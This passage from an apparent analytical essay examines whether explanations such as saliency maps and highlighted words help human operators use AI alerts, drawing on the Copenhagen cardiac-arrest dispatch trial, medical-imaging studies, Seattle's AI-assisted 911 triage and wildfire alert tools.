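Later research has not filled the gap. Puticiu, Pop and colleagues (2025) searched for studies published up to October 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. The Copenhagen trial is the only randomised one they cite on recognition by dispatchers. They write that it "further validated" real-time support and give its results as 93.1% and 90.5%, but do not mention that the difference was not significant.

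### Would reasons have helped?

*To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) discusses two ways of developing the Copenhagen system further, with and without explanations. Two of the trial's authors took part. The analysis draws on four workshops with specialists in medicine, computer science and the social sciences, not on a new experiment.

Without explanations, measured performance would be the only argument for using the system. The developers would have to show that it works for the whole population, including people with regional dialects and foreign accents. If they could not, the system should at least detect speech it recognizes poorly and make no prediction. Dispatchers would also need training in what the accuracy figures mean. Amann and colleagues see a circular problem, because a trial can succeed only if dispatchers rely on the system before anyone has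 shown that relying on it helps.

In the other scenario, the system would highlight the words or phrases that contributed most to the alert. A dispatcher might notice that a remark she had dismissed early in the call had become important. She may have taken "he's snoring" as a sign of sleep, although the gasps of a person in cardiac arrest can sound like snoring. The highlight would prompt her to ask what the breathing sounds like. Or she might see that the alert rests on words unrelated to the patient's condition and dismiss the alert.

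Amann and colleagues argue that without explanations the system does not really support decisions. They say a dispatcher who disagrees with an unexplained alert can only obey or ignore it, and they call this an "epistemic gap". But the protocol they describe tells her to ask again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. The answers are evidence about the patient that does not depend on the model. An explanation would help her only if it saved time over asking those two questions or suggested a better one.

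They also write that dispatchers rarely acted adequately on the alerts. The trial's results do not fit this description well, since dispatchers recognised 296 of the 318 confirmed arrests for which the system showed an alert. Dispatchers were right to ignore the false alerts, so more compliance would have helped only with the 22 arrests they did not recognise.

Neither group in the trial received explanations, so the trial cannot show whether explanations would have changed the result. Possible causes of the 22 missed arrests include the lack of explanations, the high rate of false alarms and the limited training. Hildt points out that no study has investigated why dispatchers disregarded alerts. To test whether explanations make a difference, a service would have to compare alerts with and without them on the same kinds of calls.

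Amann and colleagues do not treat explanations as a substitute for such testing. They want developers to check whether the highlights are valid and whether dispatchers can use them during a call. They also advise against laws that would require explanations for every clinical system, because the need varies by system.

### Experiments that added explanations

Researchers have run this comparison with doctors reading medical images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. Most were small, with a median of ten participants, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

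In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad saliency maps. The prediction improved accuracy significantly, but adding the maps made no significant further difference. The surgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so the last 0.8 points may also come from looking at the scans again.

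The maps led surgeons to change some answers, and 31% of those changes were wrong. A rough calculation suggests that such changes were few and that surgeons mostly kept the answers they had given after seeing the prediction. If every surgeon graded all 25 scans, a gain of 0.8 percentage points is about 7 more correct answers out of 875. If each change also turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, 100 changes would add 69 correct answers and remove 31, a net gain of 38. A gain of 7 would therefore take about 18 changes.

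Other studies in the review also found little benefit from highlighting. Saliency maps did not make 16 orthopaedists more accurate. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, adding maps of the tumour's location made the display harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy, without changing trust. At one hospital, 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when shown predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps for chest X-rays of patients with suspected COVID-19. That study had no version without heat maps, so it cannot separate their effect from that of the predictions. A study of carotid ultrasound scans did report better diagnoses at three centres.

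The most important test of an explanation is whether it helps an operator notice that the model is wrong. Only six of the 51 studies tested this explicitly, and only two of those reported a benefit. In one study, ten clinicians went along with the model 86% of the time, even on cases the researchers had chosen because the model misclassified them. The rate was much the same whatever explanation they saw, including SHAP.

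A larger experiment, which the reviewers discuss separately, involved 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heat maps, with or without added numbers, did not make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so a faulty attribution method cannot explain the result. One possible reason is that physicians do not use explanations to check for errors. In an eye-tracking study, they did not look at explanations more when the model's advice was unsafe.

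The strongest direct comparison comes from a 2023 trial in the medical journal JAMA, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge three possible causes. They randomly assigned each clinician to see a model's predictions alone or with heat maps on the chest X-ray. Some of the predictions came from models deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients.

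| What the clinician saw | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and that gain was not significant. Clinicians could have used the maps to see that the model was relying on the wrong areas, but few seem to have done so. The harm from a bad model was much larger than the benefit from a good one, which is a reason to look for bad models before staff see their scores.

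People can sometimes spot wrong scores without an explanation. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault had caused the county's risk model to display some incorrect scores. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They saw a score without reasons, but they also had the caller's account and the family's records. Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed workers in the same county for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), and found that the workers used context the model did not have, such as why a caller might be making the report.

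The child welfare workers had evidence from outside the model, which the clinicians with heat maps largely lacked. A heat map highlights the parts of an X-ray linked to the model's prediction, but the clinician can already see the X-ray, so the map gives her nothing new to compare with the prediction.

Explanations that give people something to compare have done somewhat better. In one study reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, ten clinicians became more accurate after seeing arguments for and against a diagnosis. Both studies were small. In the largest study of this type in the review, 118 participants preferred seeing images altered to change the model's answer over seeing highlights from LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. But the participants were not medical experts, and the study measured understanding,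 trust and satisfaction, not whether decisions about patients were correct.

Ud Din and colleagues counted 101 uses of explanation methods in the 51 studies, of which 45 were gradient methods and two were attention maps. Clinicians have tested gradient heat maps on images fairly often and found that they add little to accuracy, but hardly anyone has tested whether attention weights do better or worse. This evidence comes from images, and a dispatcher may use highlighted words differently.

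### Corti's system in Seattle

Seattle's fire department has used AI from the Danish company Corti on live emergency medical calls since December 2023. The public learned of it only in 2026, when Beekman reported it in *The Seattle Times*. Corti's technology was also the subject of the Danish research on cardiac arrest, and the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, co-authored the Copenhagen trial.

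Seattle uses the AI for a different decision, whether to transfer a caller to a nurse line in Texas. When the AI classifies a caller's problem as minor, a message on the dispatcher's screen suggests the transfer. The nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment or order an ambulance. The dispatcher decides whether to transfer the call, and the department does not penalise dispatchers who ignore the message. Public descriptions of the system do not mention any reasons shown with the message.

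A dispatcher who believed a false alert in Copenhagen sent too much help, but one who believes a wrong prompt in Seattle may send too little. Merely persuasive explanations would be more dangerous in Seattle because more callers who need help at once would have to wait for it. In 2022, before the prompts began, a woman waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after dispatchers transferred her to the nurse line, and was later found dead.

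The department has released little evidence of the prompts' effects. Transfers to the nurse line rose by 32%, less than the 50% Corti had announced. Dispatchers may therefore be following the prompts, but the rise does not show that they are transferring the right callers. The prompts were also meant to make dispatchers use the nurse line at more similar rates, but Sayre has said this did not happen. In May 2026 the department had no figures on whether callers were better or worse off.

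Such figures would be hard to produce, because the city does not track how long callers wait for ambulances that the nurses order. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that fire officials said at a city council hearing in September that the University of Washington was evaluating the system, but gave no details. An evaluation would need to count how many callers, with and without a prompt, turned out to need an ambulance quickly. Adding explanations to the prompts would not substitute for that count.

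### Errors before the classifier

EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that a technology officer warned the city in a 2019 memo that AI on emergency calls could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race, and that the fire department did not address the warning before it began the live prompts. Explanations could easily miss this problem. Such bias can arise because automatic speech processing works better for some speakers than for others, according to the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, which the linguist Emily Bender co-writes. A service therefore cannot assume that the technology works for callers whose speech nobody has tested.

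Hildt describes the Copenhagen system as two models in sequence, the first of which turns the audio into text and the second of which classifies the text. The system had difficulty with dialects, accents and callers who did not speak Danish. An attribution for the second model assigns numbers to the words in the transcript, so it cannot show that the first model got a word wrong.

An explanation can be faithful to the model's score even when the transcript is wrong. Take the two-phrase model from earlier sections, with a logit of −3 + 2·x1 + x1·x2, and suppose a caller with a strong accent says that the patient is unresponsive and not breathing. The correct input is (1,1), and the risk score is 0.5. If the speech recogniser writes "now breathing" instead of "not breathing", the input becomes (0,1) and the score falls to 0.05. Integrated gradients then gives both phrases an attribution of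 0, relative to a call that contains neither phrase.

The dispatcher would probably never see that explanation, because a score of 0.05 triggers no alert. Explanations that appear only with alerts cannot help with the emergencies a model misses, and poor speech recognition is likely to cause this kind of error.

The opposite mistake is easier to catch. If the caller says "now breathing" and the recogniser writes "not breathing", the dispatcher can notice the error because the display highlights a phrase that contradicts what she has just heard. The attribution helps by choosing which words of the transcript she sees, but its numbers would be the same if the caller had really said "not breathing".

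Gradients cannot trace the score from the transcript back to the audio. Once the recogniser has chosen a word, a tiny change in the audio leaves the word unchanged, so no useful gradient passes from the text to the sound. A single network that worked directly on the audio would avoid this problem. Its attributions could show the second in which the caller said the phrase, but they would not show whether the network had misheard it.

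Highlighted words may also leave out part of what a model uses. Seattle's fire chief told the council that the prompts depend on the caller's words, pace and tone. If so, a display that highlights only words would not show when a calm voice had caused a prompt. Dispatchers would need to know when tone affected a prompt, because people differ in how they sound when they are in pain or afraid.

Checking the transcript is a more direct remedy. Seattle is trying this with another Corti product, which takes notes for ambulance crews. According to the Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), the crew corrects the transcript before a language model extracts medical information from it, and each extracted item links back to the transcript. The crew can therefore catch recognition errors before they affect the result. A dispatcher has no time to correct a transcript during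 a call, but supervisors could compare transcripts with recordings afterwards and measure the error rate for each group of callers.

FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* describes an assistant in the neighbouring county that monitors emergency calls and ticks off the information the dispatcher has collected. If the assistant ticks "address" and the caller has not given one, the dispatcher can tell at once. These ticks are easier to verify than a probability of cardiac arrest would be, because the assistant does not estimate risk.

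### Dispatch, triage and wildfire planning

How useful an attribution can be depends on how long the operator has and what she can compare it with.

| Task | Time to act | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency dispatch | Seconds | The caller's answer to one more question |
| Hospital triage | Minutes | The patient, the vital signs and the record |
| Wildfire planning | Hours | Weather stations, field reports and other forecasts |

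Copenhagen dispatchers took an average of 20 seconds to recognise a cardiac arrest after an alert, and 22 seconds when the alert was hidden from them. An explanation that takes ten seconds to read would use up half of those 20 seconds. A dispatcher can probably take in only one or two phrases, and they are worth showing only if they lead to a better question than "Is he breathing normally?" A precise number beside each phrase would not help the dispatcher choose the question.

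A triage nurse has more time and can see the patient. If an attribution shows that a low oxygen reading raised the urgency, she can move the sensor to another finger and measure again. If the new reading is normal, the service can rerun the model with the corrected value. When an alert reports a rise in risk, she needs an explanation of the rise, like the one the frozen baseline provides.

A nurse's own checks also catch some of what the model missed. An experienced nurse will worry about a patient who looks grey and sweats heavily, even if the score is low and whatever the explanation contains. A dispatcher has only the caller's voice and description, which is the same information the model had.

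A fire manager who places crews for the next day can examine an explanation in detail. If dry vegetation accounts for most of a district's score, she can check the model's moisture value against field measurements and request a new forecast if it is out of date. She may also have to justify her decision to other districts that wanted the same crew. By contrast, Amann and colleagues note that dispatchers seldom have to explain their use of the system to anyone else.

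But the fire manager gets poorer feedback than the dispatcher. An ambulance crew can find out within minutes whether a patient is in cardiac arrest, and the service can then tell the dispatcher. If a district with a 10% fire probability does not burn, the forecast may still have been right, so the manager would need many forecasts to learn when an explanation is a reason to doubt the score. Explanations are more practical for fire managers because they have more time, but no experiment described here has tested whether explanations improve their decisions.

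The time available also changes when a fire has already started. Watch Duty, a nonprofit that sends wildfire alerts to the public, uses an AI tool to transcribe emergency radio traffic. Google's *How Watch Duty is using Gemini to get wildfire alerts out faster* (2026) reports that the tool cut the word error rate on poor-quality audio from 38% to 22.34%, which is still more than one error for every five words spoken. Watch Duty's reporters therefore treat a flagged transmission as a lead and verify the fire before they alert anyone. To verify it, they need the recording and a location more than they need to know which words triggered the flag.
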